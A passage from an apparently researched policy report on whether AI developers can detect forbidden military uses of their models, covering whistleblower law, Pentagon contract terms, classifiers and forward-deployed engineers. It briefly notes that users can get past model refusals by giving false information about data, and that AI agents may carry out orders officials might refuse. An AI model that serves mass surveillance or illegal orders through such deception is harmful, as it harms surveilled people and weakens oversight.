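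What she saw must also fit a category the laws protect. Section 4701 covers violations of a law, rule or regulation related to a Department contract, gross mismanagement of a contract, gross waste, abuse of authority, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. Breaking a usage limit does not automatically violate the law.

Abuse of authority comes closest. The statute defines it as an arbitrary and capricious exercise of authority that is inconsistent with the Department's mission or with "the successful performance of a Department contract". The engineer could argue that a contract is not performed successfully when officers ignore its terms. The Department could answer that a commander who followed legal advice on an authorized mission did not act arbitrarily. The Department probably has the better argument if the use was lawful and the limit was worded unclearly.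 The engineer's position would be stronger if the officers knew exactly what the contract forbade and went ahead anyway.

The statute also protects a report based on a reasonable belief that turns out to be wrong. Someone who finds thousands of Ohio phones in a military file could reasonably suspect illegal surveillance, and section 4701 could then protect her report even if the unit had lawful authority. Her claim to protection would be weaker if she knew that the lawyers had approved the search and she objected only because the contract forbade it.

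Reports about autonomous weapons are harder to fit into these categories, because no statute bans such weapons. A use that broke the Department's own directive on human judgment might count as a violation of a rule. The employee could also cite a danger to public safety if a faulty system might hit civilians, but a lawful strike that worked as intended would be hard to report on that ground.

Section 3234 is somewhat broader because it covers mismanagement, which since 2022 need not be "gross". An agency that disregards its supplier contracts could plausibly be mismanaging them. But the remedy looks weaker. Section 3234 leaves enforcement to the president, whereas an employee covered by section 4701 can sue the employer before a jury if the Department denies relief or takes too long.

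The type of agreement may also matter, because section 4701 applies to contracts awarded by the head of an agency. The Department often buys prototypes through "other transaction" agreements, which the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* describes as legally binding contracts that differ from traditional procurement contracts. The wording of section 4701 leaves unclear whether it covers an engineer working under one of these agreements. This matters to AI companies because the Department's July 2025 awards to four developers were for prototypes.

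A cleared employee doing intelligence work can also take a complaint to Congress through an inspector general if it qualifies as an "urgent concern". The U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to Inspectors General of the intelligence community* defines this to include a serious or flagrant problem in an intelligence activity involving classified information, but excludes differences of opinion on public policy. Breaking a contract is more than a difference of opinion, but officials could easily describe a dispute over a supplier's limits as a policy disagreement.

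The Justice Department's *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) read a parallel provision narrowly, excluding conduct unrelated to an intelligence activity under the director of national intelligence. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has since given inspectors general sole authority to decide what qualifies as an urgent concern. If program B plans military strikes, it may not count as an intelligence activity.

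The complaint about Gabbard shows how slowly this route can move. According to a letter published by Senator Warner's office (2026), an intelligence employee filed it in May 2025, eight congressional leaders gained access to it on February 2, 2026, and three weeks later the employee still lacked directions for contacting the intelligence committees securely. AP reported that Gabbard's general counsel had warned Bakaj that he or his client could face criminal charges if they improperly revealed classified material to lawmakers. Gabbard denied wrongdoing and said she had acted quickly once she learned that the complaint still had to go to Congress. Two inspectors general had found the complaint's main allegation not credible, so a stronger complaint might have moved faster.

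These laws were written mainly for employees whose employers don't want them to talk. Here the employer wants the information, and the engineer has more to fear from the customer. Section 4701 forbids a company to punish her, even at an official's request, unless the request is a mandatory directive within the official's authority. An order removing her from program B might well fall under that exception.

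### Whom the engineer can tell

In the hypothetical case, program B belongs to a military command outside the intelligence community. The company's chief executive and board have no clearances. Its senior manager for classified work and one staff lawyer hold Top Secret clearances, but neither is approved for B yet.

| Person | Can she describe the log? | What the chief executive may learn |
|---|---|---|
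| A colleague approved for B and working on the same fault | Yes | Nothing classified |
| Her team leader, approved only for A | No | That she has an unspecified concern, if saying so reveals nothing secret |
| The senior manager | Only after the program's officials approve him | His recommendation, without the classified reasons |
| The staff lawyer | Only with approval and a need-to-know | Advice that contains no classified facts |
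| A Department contract official with access to B | Yes | Whatever the agency agrees to release |
| An inspector general's investigator with access to B | Yes | Probably nothing, since neither law requires a report to the company about the use itself |
| A congressional staff member with access to B | Yes, through secure channels | Probably nothing, unless the committee makes its findings public |
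| The chief executive or a director | No | An unclassified summary, if the agency approves one |

She will probably start with the contract official, who can hear the whole story and may be able to stop the search. She can also ask the official to approve a sentence she can give her company and to grant the senior manager access to B. If the official refuses both requests, she can still go to the inspector general, but her chief executive may renew the contract without knowing that she thinks the customer has broken it.

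## What the AI contracts say about developer access and inspection

The engineer would have an easier time if her company's contract named a cleared person at the company who may hear about such a log, let the company inspect the customer's records, and required the Department of Defense to report breaches. Outsiders can't tell whether any AI developer has obtained such terms, because neither the Department nor the developers appear to have published a complete agreement for classified networks. The public has some heavily redacted government documents, some passages that OpenAI chose to publish, and press reports about the rest.

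The government documents come from a lawsuit that The Intercept brought under the Freedom of Information Act. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages about the Department's deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Only one of the contracts, OpenAI's, reflects a deployment on classified networks. When The Intercept published the article in September 2026, it was still waiting for the other developers' equivalent documents, and the government does not appear to have released them since.

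### The 2025 prototype agreements

The earliest of the released documents are the four developers' prototype agreements from 2025. OpenAI's agreement dates from June, a month before the others, and now runs to June 2027, according to the contract database HigherGov.

All four agreements contain a clause on two-way information sharing. The companies were to brief the Department on how their models perform, supply case studies of current and likely uses, forecast risks, and join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a hypothetical scenario. The Department could give them test datasets for military tasks, its plans for adopting AI, and "appropriate briefings on DoD operational missions and threats". Some briefings under the clause were to take place in classified settings.

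This clause probably gives a developer more knowledge of military work than most software vendors get. It also helps with need-to-know, because an official who briefs the developer's cleared staff on a mission can cite the contract. But the briefings are optional, and the Department picks the missions. Because the briefings are meant to guide the technology's development, an officer describing how a command hopes to use a model has little reason to mention how another office has already used it. The passages that The Intercept quoted give the developer no right to see prompt logs.

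The 2025 arrangement had one advantage for a developer checking on its customer. When OpenAI announced its award, it said that every use had to be consistent with its own usage policies, so a reviewer could have compared a use with rules that OpenAI had written and knew how to interpret. Most of the limits in the 2026 agreement refer instead to the government's laws and policies.

### OpenAI's published terms

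The agreement for classified networks is dated February 27, 2026. OpenAI published parts of it the next day in a statement that listed three red lines, or uses it would not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring.

The contract language in the same statement is narrower than OpenAI's red line. It lets the Department use the system "for all lawful purposes" and bans directing autonomous weapons without a person in charge only where a law, a regulation or the Department's own policy already requires human control. Where none of them does, the Department could cross the red line without breaking the clause, which is what an inspector would have to enforce.

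OpenAI answered part of this objection by saying its contract fixes the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, so later changes cannot loosen the limits. The published text only partly supports this. It cites Directive 3000.09, the Department's policy on autonomous weapons, dated January 25, 2023. But it gives no date for the laws and policies that may require human control, and it refers to "applicable" directives on intelligence work. A passage that OpenAI has not published may also fix these rules as they stood at signing.

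The surveillance clause drew more criticism. It originally barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing legal authorities. In Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026), Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out that agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers. Using an AI model to analyze enough of that data, he said, may amount to mass surveillance.

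On March 2, OpenAI announced additional contract language under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The Department understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking with commercially acquired personal data. On paper, this is an improvement and largely meets Jain's objection. If OpenAI had supplied the model in program B, the search of Ohio phones would break the contract, provided that the unit meant to track Americans.

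However, intent is hard to establish from a log, which records what someone asked but rarely why. The unit could reply that it was looking for a foreign agent and that the Ohio phones were incidental. A reviewer would need to question the people who ran the search, or at least read the order behind it. In her July letter to the defense secretary, Warren asked whether the AI contracts allow "incidental, non-targeted surveillance", and the published wording doesn't settle the question.

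OpenAI also said the Department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, "like the NSA", would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This would keep the model out of some of the offices most likely to handle such data. But the contract passages OpenAI quoted do not include this promise, so it is unclear whether the promise is legally binding or whether it covers an intelligence unit inside an ordinary military command.

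The status of the March additions was uncertain at first. On March 3, sources told Axios that the two sides had not yet formally signed the revised agreement, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told The Intercept in September that the signed agreement reflects all three red lines. Some such language is probably in force, but the released amendment can't confirm it because it predates the March wording.

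The two sides may also interpret the same words differently. When asked on X whether the contract would let the Pentagon analyze commercially available data at scale, an OpenAI representative replied that the Pentagon had no legal authority to do so. The Intercept (2026) called this false, citing a declassified 2022 report on the government's collection of such data, including by the Pentagon. A critic in the article suggested that OpenAI and the Pentagon might understand the contract differently. If so, they could disagree about whether a use was a breach or routine, even if an inspector had full access to the logs.

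### Verification and termination

OpenAI says its deployment architecture will "enable us to independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", partly by running and updating classifiers. But the contract language it has published does not give the company a right to inspect records or receive prompt logs.

Part of the claim is quite plausible. OpenAI supplies the model only through the cloud and will not install it on edge devices, such as a computer aboard a drone. It can probably check this restriction without reading any prompts, because it installs the model and should know where. OpenAI also argues that a cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need an edge device. This is less certain, because a weapon with a reliable data link could in principle take instructions from a distant server. To rule that out, OpenAI would have to know what the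 Department had connected to the model.

For surveillance, verification depends on who receives the classifiers' alerts. If a classifier flags a request to sort phones by address, someone must open the request, find out whose phones they are, and ask what the unit was doing. OpenAI said that cleared safety and alignment researchers would be "in the loop", but that phrase leaves open whether they can open flagged requests and follow them up. If they can, OpenAI has something close to an audit right. If the alerts go only to military officials, the classifiers help the Department supervise itself but give OpenAI very little information.

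"Independently" also seems too strong in both cases, because OpenAI's staff need clearances and system accounts from the customer they are checking. In early March, Fortune described the technical safeguards as systems OpenAI still planned to build.

OpenAI said it could terminate the contract if the government violated the terms, "as with any contract", but that it didn't expect this to happen. It has not published the termination clause, so the public doesn't know whether OpenAI would have to give notice, prove the breach, or keep supplying the model during a dispute.

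Termination is also a poor remedy for most breaches. A company would hardly give up its classified business over one mistaken query, and the Department knows this. A developer would be better off also having smaller remedies, such as a right to a written explanation or to suspend one office's access. OpenAI's contract may include such remedies, but the company has not published any.

### The released amendment and the disputed draft

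The government released a redacted version of the February 27 amendment, and the legible parts confirm some of OpenAI's account. According to The Intercept, one clause provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military and help government employees install and use the system. They may go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. The clause describes the engineers as technical help. How well such engineers work as a safeguard depends on what they see on the job.

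The amendment also has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of its text. The section might give OpenAI access to logs or a right to inspect, or it might equally describe how military officials supervise the model, with no role for OpenAI. The heading is some evidence that the two sides negotiated about oversight, but it isn't evidence for or against OpenAI's claim of independent verification.

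None of the released xAI or Google documents contains an oversight section, but either company may have negotiated one. OpenAI's section appears in its amendment for classified networks, and the government had not yet released the matching documents for xAI or Google.

A separate dispute shows that even a released document may not be the contract. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reported on a version of the OpenAI agreement numbered P00003. That version listed "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables and defined them as models designed for national security that have "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would turn down few of the military's requests.

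OpenAI said that this was an earlier draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the final agreement doesn't include it. The Intercept had reason to doubt this, because its request excluded drafts, the document carried no draft marking, and a separate paper shows that both sides signed off on an expanded P00003 on February 6. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the executed contract but withdrew the confirmation hours later. Days later, the lawyer said that it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, without saying when.

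OpenAI's explanation is plausible because the February 6 signatures show that the parties agreed to some version of P00003, but not which one. The Department's denial was more guarded. A spokesperson said the phrase appears in no "active" contract with OpenAI, which leaves open whether an earlier contract contained it. The February 27 amendment has the same heading about mission models, but the text beneath it is blacked out. Until the government produces the version it promised, the available copy of P00003 is good evidence of what the Department wanted but not of what OpenAI accepted. The Intercept has disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the official's reversals are on record regardless of its motives.

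The wording matters to a developer that hopes to detect forbidden uses. A refusal stops a request and can also leave a trace a reviewer could search for. If the model rarely refuses, the reviewer has to find forbidden requests among the ones it answered.

### Google, xAI and the other suppliers

Almost everything known about Google's terms comes from press reports, beginning with a story in the technology publication The Information in April 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), the agreement allows use for "any lawful government purpose" and gives Google no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". An official confirmed to the Examiner that the agreement includes the "lawful use" language. The Information also reported that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at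 the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps full discretion over its own safety settings.

Google could in principle have agreed that it may not block an operation and still obtained the right to review the logs each year. The reported terms neither mention nor exclude such a review. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on aspirational language with no legal restrictions.

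Because Google promised to adjust safety settings on request, it could learn something about how its AI is used. If an official asks it to relax a filter that blocks questions about explosives, Google learns that someone has a use for the answers. It would learn much less from a general request to relax every filter, and the public doesn't know how specific the requests must be.

Google's spokesperson said that the company offers access to its commercial models, "including on Google infrastructure", under industry-standard terms. The statement also covered unclassified projects, and the spokesperson didn't explain who runs which systems. It would matter a great deal if Google ran the servers for the classified work and kept the logs. More than 600 Google employees had urged the company to refuse all classified work because otherwise, they wrote, harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge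 or the power to stop them". They were predicting what classified work would be like and did not claim to have read the contract.

Even less is public about the other suppliers' agreements. xAI reached its agreement on classified systems in February. The Department has disclosed little about the eight agreements of May 1 beyond the permitted purpose, "lawful operational use". It is also not public whether the May agreements replaced the earlier terms with OpenAI, Google and xAI.

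The table compares the terms for classified networks. "Notice of breach" is a requirement that the Department tell the developer about a forbidden use. Anthropic has no column because it refused the follow-up agreement for classified networks.

| Term | OpenAI | Google | xAI (SpaceX) | Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS, Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff access | Engineers working inside the military (released document); cleared researchers "in the loop" (company statement) | Not public | Not public | Not public |
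| Access to logs | Not public; OpenAI says it runs classifiers | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Inspection right | Not public; the government blacked out "System Oversight" (released document); OpenAI claims it can verify its red lines | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Notice of breach | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Remedy | Termination (company statement) | Not public; no veto over lawful operational decisions (press report) | Not public | Not public |

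OpenAI asked the Department to offer the same terms to every AI developer. Google's reported terms appear to differ from OpenAI's, so either the Department did not make OpenAI's terms standard or Google did not want them. A developer negotiating now can cite OpenAI's agreement as a precedent for cleared staff, but has no public precedent for a right to inspect.

### Why the Department refuses vendor vetoes

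Hegseth's January 9, 2026, memorandum on AI strategy requires the Department of War to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He gave the acquisition under secretary 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

The memorandum has only one sentence about usage policies and argues mainly for speed. Hegseth described military AI as a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted the newest models in military hands within 30 days of their public release, and he told officials to treat delays in contracting, testing and certification as obstacles to remove. A supplier that had to approve each unusual use would also cause delay.

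Officials have since added that they refuse to let private companies have the final say over how the military uses a program, though they say they don't want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or use fully autonomous weapons, the Washington Examiner reported. Their position has considerable merit because commanders, unlike company executives, answer to elected officials and military law. A commander who relies on a model during an operation also has to know that the supplier won't withdraw it over a disputed reading of a contract.

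Some of the Department's critics share the worry about corporate power. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told The Intercept that private corporations were gaining the power to make decisions in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations". The Intercept also reported her objection that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. The same objection applies to a developer that inspects a customer worth $200 million to it, since the developer may prefer not to find problems.

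The critics' main answer is that "lawful" permits too much. Warren wrote that a standard allowing every lawful use "leaves the door wide open" to violations of civil liberties and harm to civilians. On this view, the Department's assurances aren't enough, because if it doesn't want to conduct mass surveillance, it would lose little by accepting an enforceable ban. Officials could reply that they would lose the freedom to handle borderline cases, where their lawyers and the supplier's would disagree.

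The Department's case against a veto seems strong, but its case against inspection seems much weaker. A cleared reviewer who reads a sample of logs three months later can't interrupt an operation. The memorandum's ban on usage constraints does not mention such a review, and a contract could allow any lawful use while letting the developer see how its model was used. The Department might answer that inspection leads to a delayed veto, because a developer that disliked what it found could refuse to supply the next model. That could happen, but the Department has eight suppliers and could bear the loss of one.

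Broad permission makes inspection less useful. If a contract allows every lawful use and nothing else restricts use, a reviewer can look only for illegal conduct, which inspectors general and military lawyers already look for. An audit right is therefore most useful to a developer that has also kept some limits of its own.

Two other orders in the memorandum could help such a developer. Hegseth told the chief digital and AI office to measure how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions, so some records of use should exist even if no supplier asks for them. He also authorized the office to release Department data to "cleared users with valid purpose", within security rules, and required officials who refuse its data requests to justify the refusal within seven days. A developer whose contract made review part of its work could argue that its reviewer had a valid purpose.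 But Hegseth was trying to speed up AI development, and an official could fairly object that the orders were not meant for checking on the military.

### Requests from Congress and the defense bill

On July 6, Warren asked Hegseth to provide the full terms of all eight May agreements, and any changes proposed during negotiations, by July 20. She wanted to know whether the terms were identical, whether OpenAI's had changed since February 28, and whether any company had received narrower language that the Department had not offered Anthropic. Her questions about safeguards covered surveillance and autonomous weapons but not a developer's right to inspect, although the full contracts would also show whether developers have that right. She had already written to him in March, and the Department does not appear to have published a reply to either letter.

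In a related request in October, House Democrats Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia asked for a closed briefing on the AI chatbots that the president and his staff use, according to *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026). The briefing would cover the vendor contracts, the rules for keeping records, and the systems for detecting misuse. As the senior minority members of their committees, Raskin and Garcia can't compel a briefing by themselves. Their letter concerned the White House, so an answer might not reveal anything about the Department's contracts.

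Wilkinson also described guidance from the National Archives, which oversees federal records. Under that guidance, agencies should keep AI inputs and results when they rely on them to make decisions or conduct official business. Each agency decides when a use meets that test, so an inspection clause would be safer if it required the customer to keep the logs than if it relied on records law.

Congress may change some of this through the annual defense bill. The version the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June would require autonomous weapons and related military AI systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and to give operators adequate monitoring data. It would also set up a repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The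 committee version's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in separate bills from several Democratic senators.

These provisions would create records that an inspector could use as evidence. But as the association describes them, they are duties within the military and give developers no access to the records. A repository of failures might also miss forbidden uses in which the model worked as intended.

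By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the 2027 National Defense Authorization bill, while the Senate's had cleared only committee (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Section titles in a House Armed Services Committee print refer to a framework for rapid deployment of AI models and an update of the policy on autonomous systems. Congress does not appear to have published a final text by early December.

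The previous year's defense act directs the intelligence agencies' chief information officer to write model contract terms for AI, covering data rights, dependence on proprietary information, and competition among suppliers. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), a law firm's summary, says the terms won't be mandatory but will probably influence contracts. These are mostly a buyer's concerns, but if the officer added a standard clause on developer review, a company could ask for it without having to write its own.

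Congress has shown more interest in inspecting developers than in helping them inspect the military. A bill from senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would cover companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). These companies would have to tell the Department who has access to their model weights, report security incidents such as theft within 72 hours, and report serious flaws or worrying model behavior within seven days of finding them material. They would also have to certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

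A developer could ask for the same arrangement in reverse. The Department would notify the company's cleared manager within a week of finding a forbidden use, and an official would certify each quarter that the Department knew of no others. No outsider would have to enter a secret program, although the certifying official would need access to all of them. The developer would still depend on the Department's honesty, but having to sign the certification would give the official a reason to ask what the units were doing.

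## What forward-deployed engineers do and see

How much OpenAI's engineers inside the military can learn about the use of a model depends on the job they do there.

### The job

Palantir created the forward-deployed engineer role in its early years, when it was building software for American intelligence agencies. Its programmers couldn't see the agencies' data, and analysts couldn't easily explain secret work to outsiders. So Palantir sent engineers to sit with the analysts, build what they needed, and bring back ideas for the main product. The role began as a way to learn about secret work from the inside, although Palantir's aim was to make its software more useful.

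AI developers have adopted the forward-deployed engineer role. In its job posting *Forward Deployed Engineer, Gov*, OpenAI asks for engineers with an active Top Secret clearance and access to compartmented intelligence. They "deeply embed" with government customers, write code for them, and take several deployments from first prototype to stable production. They spend up to half their time traveling, so no single customer has them on site all year.

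Other versions of the job vary in how close the engineer gets to operations. OpenAI's *Applied AI Engineer, Cyber, Government* describes someone who works at a client's site in Maryland alongside cyber operators and must have passed a full-scope polygraph. Anthropic's *Forward Deployed Engineer, Federal Civilian* describes similar work for civilian agencies and requires no clearance.

Neither OpenAI posting says the engineer must check whether the customer complies with usage limits. Job postings are good evidence of the work a company wants to pay for, because it has to attract people who can do that work, but they are weaker evidence about anything they leave out. OpenAI could require its engineers to report suspected breaches without mentioning it in a posting, and it would be very unlikely to advertise a classified duty. A posting also doesn't show whether the company filled the job.

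### What each task shows the engineer

Suppose a military command wants a tool that searches phone location data from a foreign port for phones that keep appearing near naval warehouses. The developer sends an engineer to build it.

A forward-deployed engineer starts by installing the model, setting up accounts and checking that the model responds to harmless test prompts she types herself. From this she learns where the model is running and perhaps which offices can use it, but not what they will ask it.

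Next she connects the data. She has to know the file has columns for device numbers, times and coordinates, and she may learn who supplied it and which country it covers. But she can write the code without seeing real records, so a careful security officer might give her invented ones.

A forward-deployed engineer learns the most from building the workflow. She writes the model's standing instructions, chooses which other software it can use, and decides where its answers go. She will find out, for example, that the model ranks phones, an analyst reviews the top twenty, and the results go to a targeting office. Someone will probably explain the tool's purpose to her, because she can't build it well without knowing. If the tool is supposed to require a person's approval for each recommendation, she will know whether that step exists, since she may be the one who adds it.

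The engineer tests the tool by running sample prompts for which she already has the right answers. OpenAI's cyber job posting lists four things for engineers to measure: technical correctness, security impact, reliability and operator effectiveness. A tool that tracked Americans efficiently could score well on all four. The command will probably also supply the sample prompts, and it has no reason to include one for a forbidden use.

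Fixing failures brings a forward-deployed engineer closer to seeing how the model is really used. An error report may include the user's prompt and the model's answer, so she might see actual phones and targets. However, people file reports when the model refuses, stalls or produces nonsense. A complaint that the model won't sort a list of Americans would reveal the request, but a user who got a good answer to the same request would have no reason to report it.

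A forward-deployed engineer might also support the tool during live operations. OpenAI's amended contract allows its engineers to work at combatant commands, so some of them may see requests as they arrive. This is likely the best view an engineer will get of how the tool is used, but it covers only one mission at one command, and she is there to watch for faults.

### After the engineer leaves

Under the cyber posting, engineers are expected to complete "clear operational handoffs", after which the customer's own staff run the tool. From then on, the engineers know how the tool was designed but not how people are using it.

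Three months later, someone at the command loads a file of data on phones from Ohio. The columns are the same, so the tool works without changes. If her company asks, the engineer will truthfully say that she built a tool for studying a foreign port. The command may not have misled her either, because it may have had no other plans when she built it.

Knowing a system's design is more useful for checking limits on weapons than limits on data use. An officer can swap one data file for another in a minute, but connecting a model to a drone takes engineering work that the developer's engineer might do or hear about. She still wouldn't know how carefully officers use the approval step, because the design is the same whether an officer studies every recommendation or approves two hundred in ten minutes.

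Before she leaves, an engineer can reduce this problem by making the tool record the country each file comes from and flag any file with American locations. OpenAI's posting for government engineers already asks them to build "observable systems", which in software usually means systems that record enough about their operation for someone to diagnose faults. The same records could help a reviewer, but they would stay with the command, and the engineer would need permission to come back and read them.

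### Chat tools and single-purpose systems

An engineer would learn much less from a general chat tool than from the port tool. People use it to translate documents, write code, summarize reports and fix grammar. She has no workflow to design, so she can learn the purpose of a request only from the user's prompt. While maintaining the tool, she sees response times, failed requests and perhaps the total requests from each office. An officer could paste in phone records or edit a speech, and the engineer would see only the request count change.

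The port tool takes one kind of data and produces one kind of list, so an engineer who knows its design knows most of what it can do. A developer may therefore know a lot about the specialized tools its engineers built and very little about the chat tool, which has far more users.

As models improve, the developer's engineers will probably see even less. An officer who can ask a coding agent to connect a data file and build a small workflow doesn't have to wait for the developer's engineer, who then never hears about the file.

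### OpenAI's case for cleared staff

OpenAI said its red lines were "more enforceable" than those in earlier agreements because it deploys only through the cloud, runs its own safety stack and has cleared staff in the loop. In its answers to separate questions about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, it offered its personnel as "additional assurance", so it was presenting them as a supplement to its other safeguards.

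The argument is strongest if the staff and the software work together. A classifier can flag a request that an engineer would probably never have come across, but it can't determine alone whether the request is legitimate. An engineer who knows the unit could find that out, and a cleared safety researcher could then look for similar requests elsewhere and adjust the classifier.

An OpenAI researcher, writing in a personal capacity, defended the approach in the Windows on Theory post *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026). The post argues that safeguards against mass surveillance don't have to be perfect, because surveillance on that scale involves so much activity. It also warns that AI agents could replace officials who might have leaked or refused an illegal order. In an office that relies heavily on such agents, a visiting engineer might be one of the few people left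 who could notice a problem, which is a good reason to want one there.

The author concedes in the same post that secrecy makes abuse much harder to detect, and that it was too soon to know whether the contract's conditions were sufficient. These concessions are more persuasive than the post's praise for the deal, because the author works for OpenAI and had a strong incentive to defend it.

OpenAI may have obtained more than its public statement shows. Before the deal, a source told Axios that the company wanted cleared researchers to track how the technology was used and advise the government on risks (*Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, 2026). Axios expected the Pentagon to resist this as too much private influence over government work. Hours later, Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI's approach,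 including the researchers, "has now been approved".

OpenAI's statement the next day said only that the researchers would be in the loop and would "help improve systems over time". They could do that by studying wrong answers, without asking whether a use was allowed. Tracking use would be a real checking role, but the Department may have approved the general approach and left the tracking to later talks.

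Cleared staff were probably not new either. OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier classified agreement, including Anthropic's. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger thezvi replied that Anthropic already had forward-deployed engineers who could monitor queries, along with refusals and classifiers. The post relies partly on private sources and strongly favors Anthropic. Its account also seems to conflict with the court order's statement that Anthropic had no direct visibility into the Department's use, unless the engineers could see queries only in the systems they supported. Thezvi says it is unknown whether the contract guaranteed this monitoring or the Department merely permitted it. If it was only permitted, the Department could have ended it at any time.

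### Numbers, powers and reporting lines

OpenAI has not disclosed how many cleared engineers and researchers it has on this work. It also hasn't said whether they can open flagged prompts, question officers or pause a tool, or who in the company receives their concerns. In early March its national security policy lead, Connie LaRossa, said the terms of the safeguards were "still being negotiated", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. A three-month implementation period was supposed to settle the open questions and should have ended by summer, but OpenAI does not appear to have published the result.

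OpenAI's job posting for a *Strategic Delivery Lead, Intelligence Community* gives a partial picture of the reporting lines. It describes a manager who oversees projects led by forward-deployed engineers and researchers and is accountable for contractual milestones. Its examples of success include analyst time saved and the number of people adopting the new workflows. The manager also works with the customer's privacy and civil liberties officials on human oversight and "lifecycle monitoring". But the monitoring follows the intelligence community's own ethics principles and standards, and the posting doesn't mention OpenAI's red lines.

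The posting lists the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency among the organizations the government team works with. In March, OpenAI had said that serving the Department's intelligence agencies would require a new agreement, and Windows on Theory said the leadership had promised to announce any such change. The posting doesn't prove a new agreement exists, because OpenAI may be hiring ahead of one or offering these agencies unclassified products. Still, the company evidently wants cleared people at the agencies where its surveillance limit matters most.

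OpenAI also advertised a role closer to inspection (in a posting that a job board reposted), for a lead on human rights and responsible deployment in national security. The lead would help evaluate high-risk uses and write criteria so that decisions depend less on case-by-case judgment. According to the posting, the lead would assess risks in "proposed deployments". They could reject the port tool or ask for changes to it, but would need someone at the command to tell them about the Ohio file.

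### The "safety theater" memo

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, attacked OpenAI's safeguards in a staff memo that leaked in early March. The Decoder quoted him as calling such approaches "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military applications. In the passages it quoted, he discussed model refusals and classifiers but not embedded engineers.

In his memo, Amodei argued that a model lacks information about whether a person is overseeing its work and whether the data it is analyzing comes from Americans. Users can also get around a refusal by giving the model false information about the data. An engineer at the command could ask an officer both questions and might notice a false answer. This gives a developer a reason to want staff on site, provided that they are free to ask, since an engineer who sees only an error report has little more information than the model did.

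Amodei also complained that Palantir had offered Anthropic a classifier as if the problem were placating unhappy employees. Cleared engineers could be used to placate employees too, if a company told its workforce that somebody was watching but gave that person no way to report. Amodei didn't make this charge about OpenAI's engineers, and, according to The Decoder's source, OpenAI was not working with Palantir on Department projects.

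Amodei soon apologized for the memo's tone. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he said he had written it within hours of several upsetting announcements and that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He didn't return to the technical argument. The percentages are best treated as an angry rival's guess, but a model's lack of information about where its data came from is a real problem.

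OpenAI's public response didn't address embedded staff either. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in what looked like an indirect reply that it was bad for society when companies abandoned democratic norms because they disliked those in power. OpenAI also admitted that its deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic". Both companies had a large interest in how people judged the agreement, and neither gave an example of an engineer catching or missing a forbidden use.

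### Helping and inspecting

There are probably too few engineers to watch many users. If OpenAI had fifty cleared people and each read sixty prompts a day, they would read 3,000 a day. The Department sent tens of millions of prompts in five months. If the total was 30 million, that is about 200,000 a day, and the fifty people would see 1.5 percent of them. A small random sample can reveal a large surveillance program, but engineers mostly see prompts from offices that have asked for help, and an office doing something forbidden can avoid asking.

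Forward-deployed engineers also need the customer's permission to be on site. OpenAI's *Personnel Security Specialist* describes a team that helps employees get the necessary "government approvals". An official who finds an engineer too curious may be able to have her moved to another project without giving a reason that her company can check.

Even an engineer with good access has reasons not to look hard for problems. Her managers want the customer to adopt the tool, and the delivery lead's duties include helping the account grow. If she raises a mistaken concern, the officers may stop confiding in her, and she can't do her job without their help. The Intercept quoted Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, as saying that the released contracts show engineers "working in lockstep" with the Department. Goodfriend concluded that this closeness casts doubt on the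 limits the companies say they have set. An engineer who has spent six months making a tool succeed is also poorly placed to judge it, though the contracts don't show that any engineer ignored a breach.

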